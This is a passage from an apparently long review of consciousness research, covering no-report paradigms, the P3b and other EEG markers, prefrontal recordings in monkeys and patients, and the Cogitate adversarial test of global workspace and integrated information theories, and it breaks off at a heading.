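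Activity in specialized visual areas may come before awareness instead of constituting it. Aru and colleagues (2012) raised the reported visibility of faint pictures in two ways, by strengthening the image or by showing patients a clear version beforehand. Activity at six out of seven specialized visual sites followed the strength of the image, and none followed the earlier viewing. These sites do not track awareness if the earlier viewing changed what patients saw, but they might if it only made patients readier to say "seen".

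Evidence from the prefrontal cortex has improved, mainly because researchers have separated seeing from preparing a movement. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports recordings from six patients who could not plan their response until after a delay. Prefrontal activity differed between seen and unseen trials at 200 to 300 milliseconds, and a program could use it to classify whether the patient had seen the image. In a later study of nine patients, the onset times in the lateral prefrontal cortex fell into two clusters. The researchers suggest that the early cluster reflects seeing and the late one reflects what follows it, but the patients still had to decide on every trial what they would report.

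According to the review, intracranial studies together suggest that both the prefrontal cortex and the visual cortex beyond its primary area respond from about 250 milliseconds. The review doesn't establish which of the two is necessary for seeing. Timing is unlikely to show this, because the onset of these responses varies with the task, the recorded neurons and the speed of the person's response. The onset ranges from under 100 to over 300 milliseconds in the visual cortex, and from 200 to over 500 in the prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex.

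## Brain responses when nobody has to report

A volunteer who sees the striped patch remembers its tilt, judges how clear it was, chooses an answer and presses a key. A volunteer who misses it can also press a key but has no tilt to remember and much less to judge. In 2012 Jaan Aru, Lucia Melloni and colleagues argued that comparing seen and missed trials therefore mixes the activity that underlies an experience with the experience's preconditions and consequences. Consequences such as memory and decision rely heavily on frontal and parietal areas, the same areas where the GNW predicts signs of conscious access.

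According to Dehaene, this argument led several scientists to doubt that conscious vision needs the prefrontal cortex or is marked by the P3b. In 2011, Melloni and colleagues had already found that the P3b did not track perception when people had the target in mind beforehand.

### Inferring what people see

In a no-report paradigm, experimenters infer what someone perceives without asking for a response on each trial. Reports still play an indirect part, because researchers first use them to check that some other sign tracks experience and then rely on that sign alone, as Block explains in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (PFC stands for prefrontal cortex).

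*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes three strategies for studying perception without reports. Experimenters can infer what people perceive from involuntary eye movements and pupil size, as Kronemer and colleagues did with faces. They can show something that people fail to notice while busy with a task, tell them about it, and compare brain responses before and after. Or they can vary the strength of a stimulus and assume that people perceive the stronger versions more often. The last strategy changes the stimulus, so its results mean little without a second session in which people report on the same stimuli.

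If a brain response to seen stimuli disappears when participants don't have to report them, researchers usually conclude that the response was related to reporting. This conclusion depends on not detecting the response, and fMRI and scalp EEG can both miss one that is brief or involves few neurons.

### Rivalry without a report

Binocular rivalry suits these experiments because perception changes every few seconds while the images stay the same. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, note that which temporal areas are active during rivalry depends on what the images show, whereas parietal and frontal areas are active with every kind of image. Many researchers had taken the frontal activity as a sign that conscious perception needs higher-level processes.

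Frässle and colleagues (2014) tested this by showing one eye a grating that moved left and the other eye a grating that moved right. They tracked perception by recording eye movements. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that the eyes slowly follow the direction the person currently perceives, then jump back, so the recording shows which grating the person sees. The team first confirmed that these movements matched people's reports. They then used fMRI to compare rivalry, with and without reports, to a replay in which the picture on the screen really changed.

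According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the frontal activity specific to rivalry almost disappeared when people watched without reporting. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal areas are involved in reporting and introspection, not in rivalry itself.

The result is good evidence that reporting inflates frontal activity, but it is little evidence about whether the prefrontal cortex represents what a person sees. Suppose a group of prefrontal neurons represents leftward motion. It would be active whenever the person saw leftward motion, in both rivalry and replay, so subtracting one from the other would remove its activity and leave only activity specific to the switches. Marnix Naber, one of Frässle's co-authors, returned to the question with Jan Brascamp. *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (Naber and Brascamp, 2015) describes the frontal signals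 as strongly diminished, which is a weaker claim than saying they were absent.

Some frontal activity also comes too early to result from reporting a switch. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* describes recordings from patients during rivalry. Neurons in the medial frontal lobe changed their firing about two seconds before perception changed, and neurons in the medial temporal lobe about one second before. The frontal neurons did not distinguish between the images, though, so they may help cause a switch without representing what the person sees after it.

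### Prefrontal neurons that follow perception

In *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014) replied to Frässle's team that researchers should be careful not to discard relevant evidence along with the confounds. Their group had recorded directly from prefrontal neurons in monkeys.

In the first of these experiments, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012) used flash suppression, in which a monkey views an image with one eye and a different image then flashes in the other eye. The first image vanishes from awareness, although it is still being shown. The monkey doesn't have to respond. Many neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex fired according to the image that the monkey should have been perceiving at that moment. Block, in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it*, adds that nobody had trained these monkeys to tell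 images apart, so they were unlikely to be silently making a decision.

Kapoor and colleagues (2022) used upward and downward motion and, like Frässle's team, tracked perception through eye movements. Prefrontal neurons that preferred one direction switched on and off with the perceived direction, both when perception changed spontaneously and when the motion on the screen changed. In Dehaene's summary of the monkey experiments, about 20% of neurons follow perception in V1, 40% in V4 and MT, 90% in the highest visual areas of the temporal lobe, and 60 to 90% in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

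These figures show that the prefrontal cortex contains information about what a monkey perceives, which the fMRI study could not test. The share is at least as high in the temporal lobe, so the figures are no reason to favour the prefrontal cortex over it. Dehaene points out a complication with the temporal lobe, because in a no-report experiment by Hesse and Tsao (2020), face neurons there also carried information about the face that the monkey was not perceiving.

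In a third experiment, Bellet and colleagues (2022) made it harder for monkeys to think about what they saw by showing them five pictures in half a second. The researchers could identify each picture from prefrontal activity. Block is not persuaded, because the information was present as early as 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and he attributes activity that early to the first, unconscious sweep of signals through the brain. In the GNW, that first sweep is also unconscious, so he and the Paris group should agree on this point. The recordings also showed the later boost that the theory associates with access, but Dehaene describes it as radically shortened.

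### The P3b disappears

Michael Pitts and colleagues (2012) tested the P3b with a three-phase inattentional-blindness experiment. In the first phase, people performed a task while contours forming shapes appeared on the same screen, and many did not notice the shapes. The experimenters then asked about the shapes, so people noticed them in the second phase while performing the same task. In the third phase, their task was to judge the shapes.

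| Phase | Task | Aware of the shapes | VAN | P3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something else | No | No | No |
| 2 | Something else | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | The shapes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The VAN accompanied awareness in both later phases, but the P3b appeared only when the shapes mattered to the task. At least six later studies by Pitts and others found the same pattern. In *Perceptual awareness negativity*, Dembski, Koch and Pitts argue from such results that an early negative wave, which has a counterpart in hearing, is a better correlate of consciousness than the P3b.

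Dehaene considers two ways to defend the P3b as a marker of conscious access and rejects both. First, people may have missed the shapes on some trials of the second phase. But when asked, they say they saw them on 50 to 100% of trials, so missed trials would at worst reduce the average P3b to about half its size. Second, the main task might have delayed access, as in the psychological refractory period, and spread the P3b out until it was undetectable. The VAN was late in the second phase, but there was no detectable P3b even in a 600-millisecond window. The analysis also left out trials with a target for the main task, so people were only lightly distracted on the trials it included.

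He has one reservation, which applies to the VAN as much as to the P3b. People who know about the shapes may process them more thoroughly before access, or actively suppress them. Some of the difference between the first two phases may therefore come from attention rather than awareness.

### Sounds that nobody has to judge

Even when the P3b is absent, another all-or-none response could occur without a report. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, a 2021 study by Claire Sergent and colleagues, looked for one in hearing. Twenty people listened to two French vowels, played at five levels of loudness in continuous noise. In an active session, they named each vowel and rated how audible it was. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks, such as answering quiz questions.

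The team's test relied on how much the response varied from trial to trial. Suppose each trial produces a response of either 0 or 2 units. If 50% of trials produce the high response, the standard deviation is 1. At 10% it is 0.6, and when every trial produces the same response it is 0. If the brain has two states, its response should therefore vary most when a sound is near the threshold, because some trials then produce one state and some the other. If the response instead grows smoothly with loudness, there is no reason to expect variability to peak there.

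In the active session, a model with a single, smoothly growing response fitted the EEG best for the first 250 milliseconds. A two-state model fitted best for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. Using only this model and the brain activity, the team could predict which sounds people would say they had heard. On unheard trials, the late response was about the same at every loudness, as expected if ignition either happens or does not.

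In the passive session, the P3-like wave disappeared, but late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds. Its variability still peaked, though at louder sounds, probably because people were paying less attention. A program trained on the active session could detect almost all of the late activity in the passive session, whereas one trained on the passive session could detect only part of the activity in the active one. Sergent's team concludes that the active response contains the passive one and adds the processes needed for a decision.

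In estimates of where the activity came from, temporal areas and the lower prefrontal cortex were active in both sessions, but the motor and premotor areas and the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, were active only when people had a task. Sergent and colleagues call the smaller network a "global playground", in which areas share and maintain a sound for several hundred milliseconds without using it for anything, and which becomes the global workspace when people have a task.

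This is the best evidence for ignition without a report, but it is weaker evidence for a frontal contribution. Scalp EEG can mislocate activity, and the team accepts that the apparent prefrontal signal could have come from the temporal lobe. In that case, the result would be a lasting two-state response within auditory areas, which would fit Lamme's theory better than Dehaene's.

### Masked faces with and without a report

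In the 2007 masking study, the P3 grew along the same S-shaped curve as visibility, but people had to report every digit. *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (Cohen, Dembski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with faces and added blocks in which people reported nothing.

A face appeared for about 8 milliseconds, and a mask followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face began. In half of the blocks, people said whether they had seen a face. In the other half, they pressed a button when a green ring appeared, on 15% of trials. The ring surrounded the place where faces appeared but was equally likely with or without a face, so people had to attend to that spot but could ignore the faces. In the blocks with report, people said they saw the face on 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of trials at the five delays, respectively.

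Before collecting the main data, the team specified that a response that tracks awareness should barely change between the two shortest delays, rise significantly across each of the two middle steps, and barely change between the two longest. They chose the electrodes and time windows using data from 15 people, then tested those choices on 25 others. They also examined a fourth wave, the N170, which faces evoke at about the same time as the VAN and which is hard to tell apart from it.

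| Wave | Window (ms) | With report | Without report |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100–140 | Grows at short delays, then levels off | The same |
| N170/VAN | 140–200 | Grows up to a delay of 67 ms, then shrinks | Grows up to 50 ms, then stays flat |
| N2 | 250–290 | Does not follow visibility | Flat, then rises, then flat |
| P3b | 300–500 | Flat at first, then keeps rising | Absent |

Only the N2 in the no-report blocks met all the criteria. The N170/VAN grew between the two shortest delays, where people saw almost no faces. Without a report, it also stopped growing at the 50-millisecond delay, although visibility was still rising steeply. In the no-report blocks, the P3b was absent at every delay. Even with a report, it failed one criterion because it kept growing between the two longest delays.

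Oddly, the N2 tracked awareness only when participants did not report it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the much larger P3b, which is positive and overlaps the N2, masked it in the report blocks. When they split their participants by the size of the P3b, the half with smaller P3bs showed hints of the expected N2 pattern. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because they devised the test after seeing the result.

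The match between the N2 and visibility also depends on the assumption, which the team acknowledges, that faces were equally visible with and without reports. The visibility figures come from the blocks with reports, and nobody knows how many faces people saw while looking for rings. In Sergent's experiment, ignored sounds had to be louder to produce the same burst of variability. If ignored faces were also harder to see, visibility in the no-report blocks would have followed a different curve, and the N2 would match the wrong one. The ring task kept attention on the right place, which should have limited the difference.

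Sergent's team had shown with its models that an S-shaped average need not mean two states, so Cohen and colleagues also tried the variability test. Without a report, variability between 250 and 350 milliseconds rose at the threshold delay but did not fall significantly at the next delay, so the peak was uncertain. With a report, there was no such peak. The experiment shows that an S-shaped response to a picture can occur without a report, but it does not show that the response has two states.

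The N2 also lasts only 50 to 100 milliseconds and doesn't seem to fit either of the rival theories neatly. It is later and further forward than the VAN, and earlier and more local than the P3b. Cohen and colleagues think it may come from the parietal lobe, which workspace theorists could count as part of the workspace and their opponents could count as part of the back of the brain.

### Looking for a brief, stable code

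Sergent and Cohen both tested whether a pattern of activity remains stable once it forms. As in the 40-area simulation, they trained a program on activity at one moment and tested it on others. A plot of the program's accuracy shows a thin diagonal line if the pattern keeps changing, and a large square if one pattern lasts for hundreds of milliseconds. Cohen and colleagues found the square when participants reported what they perceived, but only the diagonal when they did not. They concluded that the long stable state, which the Paris group had also proposed as a signature of conscious access, reflects reporting.

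Hutchinson, Dehaene, Slagter and Pitts (2026) came to a different conclusion after reanalysing three inattentional blindness experiments that used the three-phase design. Dehaene reports that, after about 200 milliseconds, all three showed a "thick diagonal" whenever people were aware of the pictures, including in the second phase, where there was no P3b. A thick diagonal means that a program trained on one moment also works for a while before and after it, so the brain passes through a series of patterns, each briefly stable.

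These results are compatible if access without a report produces short stable periods and reporting merges them into one long period. But a series of brief states is a weaker finding than the single lasting state that the Paris group used to look for. Only experiments that fix the minimum duration in advance could show that a stable state is absent. The EEG analysis also can't show whether the stable patterns involve the prefrontal cortex.

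Dellert and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG and fMRI together during the three-phase design with faces. According to Dehaene, the prefrontal cortex responded weakly to faces whenever people were aware of them, and a much wider frontal and parietal network responded strongly once the faces mattered to the task. The EEG again showed a VAN without a P3b when people noticed the faces but did not have to judge them. These results are consistent with the prefrontal cortex contributing a little to seeing and much more to using what is seen.

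Other human evidence conflicts with this, and the method of analysis seems to matter. Cohen and colleagues cite an fMRI experiment by Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues (2022) as showing that frontal and parietal activation disappears without a report. Block cites the same experiment as one in which conscious contents could still be decoded from the prefrontal cortex. Both can be right, because a region's average activity can stay the same while the pattern within it changes. *Posterior but not frontal neural signatures of subjective visibility*, a 2026 EEG study that used two independent tasks to separate seeing from reporting, reaches the conclusion in its title. EEG is poorly suited to finding a faint frontal pattern, so this result counts more against a strong frontal response than against a weak one.

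### Has the theory been refined or has it retreated?

In his February 2026 lecture, Dehaene accepts that reporting adds brain processes that experience does not strictly need. He no longer treats the P3b as a universal sign of conscious access. He distinguishes access, in which a content enters the workspace, from conscious processing, in which a person goes on to use it. In his account, the P3b marks conscious processing and may vanish when a familiar, repeated or irrelevant stimulus leaves little to process. He still regards it as useful for finding signs of consciousness in patients who cannot respond.

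He still holds that, even without a report, activity jumps non-linearly, a brief stable state follows, and prefrontal neurons represent the content. Some behavioural evidence supports brief access of this kind. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* reports that an image delays people's responses in a second task even if they don't have to do anything with the image. The image therefore seems to occupy the workspace briefly.

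This is a retreat on the P3b, which the Paris group had used in both the masking and attentional blink experiments to argue that access is late and all-or-none. If the P3b reflects what people do with a stimulus after access, those experiments provide less evidence about access itself. Moving the critical moment from about 300 milliseconds to somewhere after 200 also brings the GNW's timing closer to that of theories that locate experience in the visual cortex.

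Replacing the P3b could still be a refinement of the theory, since its core claim was always about ignition and the P3b was only a sign of it. But the proposed replacements differ. Sergent's late response lasts about 450 milliseconds, Cohen's N2 lasts less than 100, and Hutchinson's stable patterns come in a series. Dehaene also describes the wave that replaces the P3b as the "N2 or Visual awareness negativity", although Cohen's experiment found that only the N2 followed visibility. If any of these responses can count as ignition, almost any late difference between seen and unseen stimuli would support the theory. The recordings from monkeys provide firmer support because they test the specific prediction that prefrontal neurons represent what the animal perceives.

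### People still think about what they see

Block's objection applies to those recordings too. A monkey that spends hours watching gratings move up and down, with nothing else to do, may well think about them. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem. Random daydreaming would average out, but thoughts such as "now it's going up" would not, because they change exactly when perception does. Prefrontal neurons could then represent the monkey's thoughts about the motion instead of its experience of it, even when the monkey reports nothing.

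In 2024 Block found support for this idea in Sergent's experiment. During the passive session, the experimenters sometimes asked people what was on their mind, and the late two-state response predicted whether they would answer "the sound". Sergent and colleagues took this as a sign that the response tracks awareness. Block replied that the question was about thought, so the response may track thinking about the sound. Only 19% of answers were "the sound", and only 33% even for the loudest sounds. Yet when asked to identify vowels, people were right about 95% of the time at some of these loudness levels. Many of them may have heard the sound in the background while thinking about something else, as someone can hear a noisy lorry outside while working out how to answer a question.

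The figures do not settle this, because people identified the vowels when they were listening for them. Attention makes faint sounds easier to hear, so people may not have heard some of the sounds they ignored. But the answers do show that asking people about their thoughts is a poor way to find out about their experience.

Block proposes replacing no-report paradigms with "no-cognition" paradigms, and cites an experiment by Brascamp and colleagues as an example. Each eye saw a field of randomly moving dots whose motion changed every 300 milliseconds. When the two fields had different colours, people noticed when one eye took over from the other, and fMRI showed a prefrontal difference at the switches. When the colours were the same, people could hardly tell a switch between the eyes from the changes in motion, and the prefrontal difference disappeared. Block argues that people still experienced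 the switches but didn't notice them, so the experience did not need the prefrontal cortex.

This assumes that the switches changed what people experienced. Block himself notes that rivalry can occur between images that nobody sees, so a switch in the visual cortex need not involve consciousness. If people cannot tell a switch from the surrounding changes, it gives the workspace no new content, so workspace theorists would expect the prefrontal cortex to stay quiet. But Brascamp's team had evidence that people perceived one eye's dots at a time, because when the two fields differed in density, people's estimates tended to match one field and not a blend of the two.

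Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, share Block's dissatisfaction with no-report paradigms but do not accept his solution. An experiment that removes all thought about a stimulus also removes the usual evidence that anyone experienced it. Brascamp's team had to establish what people perceived by asking them in a separate experiment.

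## The Cogitate test against integrated information theory

Supporters of a theory of consciousness can usually find a reason to discount a result that goes against it. In 2018 a group of researchers met in Seattle to plan Cogitate, a project that would make this harder. They asked leading supporters of two rival theories to agree beforehand on an experiment, on where their predictions differed and on which results would count as failures. This arrangement is called an adversarial collaboration. Dehaene represented the GNW, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented integrated information theory. Liad Mudrik, Michael Pitts and Lucia Melloni, who supported neither theory, led the project.

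*Nature* published the results of Cogitate's first experiment in 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, covers 256 participants, of whom 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had MEG, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. The theories' supporters took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The team used about a third of the sample to settle its methods and the rest to test the predictions, so the main analyses included 73 people for fMRI, 65 for MEG and about 30 for the intracranial recordings.

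### What the participants saw

Pictures appeared one at a time in the middle of a screen, at high contrast. They showed faces, objects, letters or false fonts (meaningless shapes that look like letters). Each category had 20 different items, each shown from the front, left or right, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants pressed a button for two rare targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. The other faces and objects in that block were relevant to the task, because participants had to check them against the targets, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, letters and false fonts were relevant, and faces and objects were not. A picture's orientation and duration were always irrelevant to the task.

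Unlike in most experiments on the GNW, participants could see every picture clearly, so if a mechanism that a theory requires was missing, the theory's supporters could not blame a weak signal. But finding the mechanism would be only weak evidence for the theory, since the same activity might also follow an unseen picture. The design can therefore provide stronger evidence against a theory than for it, which Ferrante and colleagues say was the aim.

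The two camps registered three pairs of predictions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | GNW |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain code what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, and adding prefrontal signals does not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How does it maintain the content? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and again after it disappears |
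| Which areas connect? | Visual areas specialized for a category stay synchronized with the early visual areas V1 and V2 | The specialized areas synchronize briefly with the prefrontal cortex |

All of these predictions concern where and when the brain should be active. Nobody calculated φ (phi), the amount of integrated information, which Tononi's theory equates with the degree of consciousness, and nobody tested whether a workspace is what makes information conscious. A theorist could accept a failed prediction, place the mechanism in another part of the brain and keep the rest of the theory.

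### Where the brain codes the content

The team trained computer programs to tell faces from objects using brain activity from irrelevant trials, then tested the programs on relevant trials, and the other way round. A program that still works has found a code that does not depend on the task. A separate program tried to tell which way a face was pointing. The approximate accuracies were:

| Method | Face or object, back of cortex | Face or object, prefrontal | Orientation of a face, back of cortex | Orientation of a face, prefrontal |
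|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Intracranial | Over 95% | 70% | 95% | Not detected |
| fMRI | 75% | 60% | 45% | Not detected |
| MEG | Above chance | Above chance | 75% | 35% |

The accuracies of the three methods are not comparable, partly because the team averaged several trials together for some analyses, which raises accuracy. Comparing regions is more informative. The team found information about category in the prefrontal cortex with all three methods, mainly in its middle and lower parts. In the intracranial recordings, this information lasted only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared.

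For the GNW to pass, the prefrontal cortex also had to contain information about orientation for at least one category. Orientation could be decoded only from the MEG data, with accuracy 2 percentage points above chance, and the analysis may have misplaced a signal that came from the back of the brain. The intracranial data were 5 to 9 times as probable if the prefrontal sites held no information about face orientation as if they held some.

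Someone who looks at a face sees which way it is turned, so the complete prefrontal code that Dehaene expects should include the face's orientation. Dehaene replies that the methods were too coarse to detect it, and that recordings from single prefrontal neurons in monkeys reveal much more detailed codes. Suppose an electrode picks up 1,000 neurons, half of which fire for faces turned left and half for faces turned right. The total activity would be the same for both, so the recording would not distinguish them. In the visual cortex, neurons with similar preferences tend to lie together, so the totals would differ.

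The reply is reasonable, but it protects the theory from any negative result obtained with electrodes of this size. Both sides had agreed beforehand that these methods were the most conclusive available. Recordings from many single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex would be a better test.

Another, simpler explanation for finding category but not orientation is that only category was useful on "irrelevant" trials. To ignore a letter while looking for a face, a participant had to notice that it was a letter. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out some task-related processing of category. If the prefrontal cortex was doing such processing, the positive result is evidence more about how people sort pictures than about how they see them.

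Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the brain would not make the programs more accurate, and it did not. But the GNW predicts the same, because its workspace broadcasts information that the processors already have, so the result does not favour either theory.

### How the brain maintains the content

The predictions about duration differ more sharply. In integrated information theory, an experience is a structure of causes and effects, so the neurons that specify it should stay active for as long as it lasts. In the GNW, ignition updates the contents of the workspace, and nothing more is needed until something changes. In between, temporary changes in synaptic strength could store the content without sustained firing, which researchers call activity-silent storage. When the picture disappears, the blank screen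 is new content, so a second ignition should follow.

The clearest results come from the intracranial recordings, which measured high-frequency activity that tracks the firing of nearby neurons. At the back of the cortex, 194 of 657 electrodes responded to pictures, and 25 of these stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Twelve of the 25 did so for every category of picture, and these were mostly in early visual areas. The other 13 preferred one category, usually faces. These sustained responses met the criterion for integrated information theory, but only just over an eighth of the responding electrodes showed them. Most face-selective electrodes responded briefly when the picture appeared, and only 8 of 53 kept responding.

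In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, 24 of them selectively for a category. None showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. A further, exploratory analysis found a single electrode that did, but its responses came with a delay of 0.15 seconds, shorter than predicted. The method could evidently detect the pattern, since it did so at 10 electrodes in the visual cortex.

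Ferrante and colleagues also measured whether the content itself persisted. They compared the pattern of activity at each moment with the pattern at every other moment. If two faces produce more similar patterns than a face and an object do, the region contains information about category. If this remains true when the moments are far apart, the information has lasted. At the back of the cortex, information about category lasted throughout a 1.5-second picture, and so did information about which object, letter or false font it was, but not which face. Information about a face's orientation was weak and had gone after half a second, although the person could still see which way the face was turned.

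The prefrontal patterns distinguished faces from objects only for a short time after the picture appeared, and not after it disappeared. They never distinguished individual items or orientations. The MEG results supported neither theory's account of duration, and the team could not rule out that some of the apparent frontal MEG signals came from elsewhere.

The GNW correctly predicted a brief response when a picture appeared, but it also predicted one when the picture disappeared, and that response was missing. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing response the most serious result for the theory. When a face gives way to a blank screen, a person's visual experience clearly changes, so the workspace should have responded.

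### Which areas connect

The team first tested connections with its preregistered measure, which resembles the phase synchrony that Gaillard and colleagues measured. The results supported neither theory. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchrony in the gamma band, but face- and object-selective sites synchronized with V1 and V2 for less than 0.75 seconds and at only 2 to 25 cycles per second. Most of this synchrony arose because both areas responded to the picture at about the same time, which makes their signals line up even if they do not influence each other. The intracranial recordings showed no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. MEG showed some, but it was early, slow and again mostly a shared response to the picture.

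The team then tried dynamic functional connectivity, which was not part of the registered test. It measures whether the strength of the rhythms in two areas rises and falls together, even if their cycles are not aligned. After the team removed the average response to the picture, the intracranial recordings showed a brief gamma-band link between the prefrontal cortex and both face- and object-selective sites at the time the GNW predicted. Links with V1 and V2 were also brief, contrary to integrated information theory.

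fMRI found that the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, was more closely linked with V1 and V2 while people viewed faces than while they viewed objects. The same was true of its links with the lower prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal cortex. There was no comparable effect for objects. fMRI cannot show whether these links lasted.

The link with the prefrontal cortex is the best result for the GNW in this part of the study, but it comes from a test the team added, and the theory failed the test its supporters had registered. The result needs repeating with the added measure registered from the start. Both measures also capture only statistical relationships.

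### Each side's reading

In the supplement to the article, Boly, Koch and Tononi conclude that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor a global broadcast is necessary. They point out that the programs identified the content most reliably from activity in the back, and that some activity there lasted as long as the picture was shown. They expect that people would still see faces if researchers switched off the prefrontal cortex.

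The experiment cannot establish this, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex that responded to the pictures. Lasting activity in the visual cortex is also not good evidence for their theory in particular. Dehaene observes that any physiologist would have predicted it, since visual neurons keep responding to a picture under general anaesthesia or when a person's attention is elsewhere.

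Boly, Koch and Tononi offer several explanations for the missing synchrony. Only 12 intracranial electrodes sampled V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The analysis included electrodes that responded at any time, whereas the registered plan called for those that stayed active throughout. The eyes also make more tiny movements after the first half second, and these change which V1 neurons respond to the picture. Finally, the relevant synchrony might occur at frequencies below the gamma band.

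The shortage of electrodes is the strongest of these points. For faces, the test of links with V1 and V2 used only four patients, which is too few for a confident negative result. The other points are weaker. Ferrante and colleagues obtained similar results when they used only activated electrodes, though this left even fewer electrodes. The slower synchrony they found ended well before the longest pictures did, so a prediction of sustained synchrony would fail at the lower frequency too. Researchers are now repeating the experiment in monkeys with denser recordings, which should show whether sparse sampling explains the missing synchrony.

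Dehaene reads the same data as support for the GNW. The prefrontal cortex produced a burst of content-specific activity that lasted about 200 milliseconds however long the picture stayed on the screen, even for pictures that people had no reason to report. This is a fair answer to those who had concluded from Frässle's experiment on binocular rivalry that frontal activity only reflects reporting. But the burst concerned category, the one feature people needed to know what to ignore, and only 24 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded selectively to category.

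He adds that the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious activity because it did not compare seen with unseen pictures. This is correct, but the objection applies equally to his own evidence, since the burst in the prefrontal cortex could be unconscious too, just as the lasting activity in the visual cortex could be.

Dehaene says that a response at the end of a picture was never a core prediction. He thinks participants were probably aware of each picture only briefly, then their thoughts moved on and they did not notice it disappear. The protocol that the two sides published in 2023 already stated that a second ignition should follow only if the person consciously detects the disappearance. But nobody measured whether participants detected it, so a missing response could always mean that they had not. The registered criteria nevertheless treated the absence of both responses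 as a problem for the theory.

### How long a picture stays in consciousness

Alex Lepauvre, a member of the Cogitate team, tested Dehaene's explanation with Micha Engeser, Dehaene and Melloni. They used the psychological refractory period because a delayed response to a second stimulus would show when a picture occupied the workspace, without participants having to report on the picture. Lepauvre's doctoral thesis, *Temporal crossroads* (2025), gives the most detailed account.

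Twenty-one people did the Cogitate task with the Cogitate pictures while also judging whether a tone was high or low. The tone came 0, 116, 232 or 466 milliseconds after a picture appeared or disappeared. The team predicted, in a preregistration, that a picture's appearance would slow the response to the tone by the same amount whatever the picture's duration, and that its disappearance would not slow it.

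The table shows how much slower people were when the tone came immediately than when it came 466 milliseconds later:

| Event before the tone | Delay |
|---|---|
| A relevant picture appears | 120 ms |
| An irrelevant picture appears | 110 ms |
| A 0.5-second picture disappears | 10 ms |
| A 1-second picture disappears | 20 ms |
| A 1.5-second picture disappears | 40 ms |

The results matched the prediction for a picture's appearance but not for its disappearance, which was followed by small but statistically significant delays for the two longer pictures. These delays were not left over from processing the picture's appearance, because they would then have shrunk as the picture lasted longer. People may instead have prepared better for later tones, making responses to early ones look slow by comparison. Lepauvre argues against this because responses at the moment a long picture disappeared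 were 30 milliseconds slower than responses 466 milliseconds after a picture appeared, when there should have been little interference. The delays after a disappearance also seemed to affect only some trials.

People may therefore have noticed the disappearance now and then. A picture still on the screen after one second always ended at 1.5 seconds, so they could predict when it would disappear. This leaves the GNW with a smaller problem, because if some disappearances reached the workspace, they should have caused prefrontal responses on those trials. Lepauvre suggests that there were too few such trials to show up in averaged recordings, or that the tone made the disappearance more useful to notice than in the original experiment.

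In a follow-up, 11 of the same people estimated how long each decision took. When a tone came with a non-target picture, their responses slowed by 140 to 150 milliseconds, but their estimates rose by only 30 to 40, so they were mostly unaware of the delay. The team also returned to the intracranial data from Cogitate and found that parts of the prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects for longer when the pictures were relevant. In the first of the two tone experiments, relevant pictures had also delayed responses for longer. The two results may be linked, but the follow-up did not reproduce the longer delay for relevant pictures, and the fusiform gyrus in the temporal lobe also held the information for longer.

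The 2026 version of the study, *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, concludes that conscious access is brief and depends on context instead of continuously following what is in front of the eyes. That is a fair description of access, but it is less certain that the experience is equally brief, for two reasons. Even an irrelevant picture required a decision not to press the button, and that decision could have caused the delay. People might also keep experiencing a picture after they have finished accessing it, as Block would expect, and Lepauvre accepts that the experiment cannot test this.

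A more direct test would ask people to notice when a picture disappears. Dehaene suggests having an object move behind a screen, so that its disappearance is meaningful. Lepauvre mentions one earlier study that found frontal and parietal activity when a picture ended, but its participants had to memorize the pictures, and every picture lasted 1.5 seconds, so the activity might have come from memory or from anticipating the end. If people reliably reported a disappearance and the prefrontal cortex still did not respond, the result would have no obvious explanation under the GNW.

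Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the field has reached an impasse because it assumes that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. They suggest that experience may have uneven rhythms, like ragtime. If they are right, the lasting visual activity in Cogitate may not have accompanied a lasting experience, and integrated information theory loses some of the support it gained from the second prediction. But people commonly say they keep seeing a picture while they look at it. An account of intermittent experience has to explain why experience seems continuous, and the usual evidence for gaps comes from reports and delays, which measure access.

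### The second experiment

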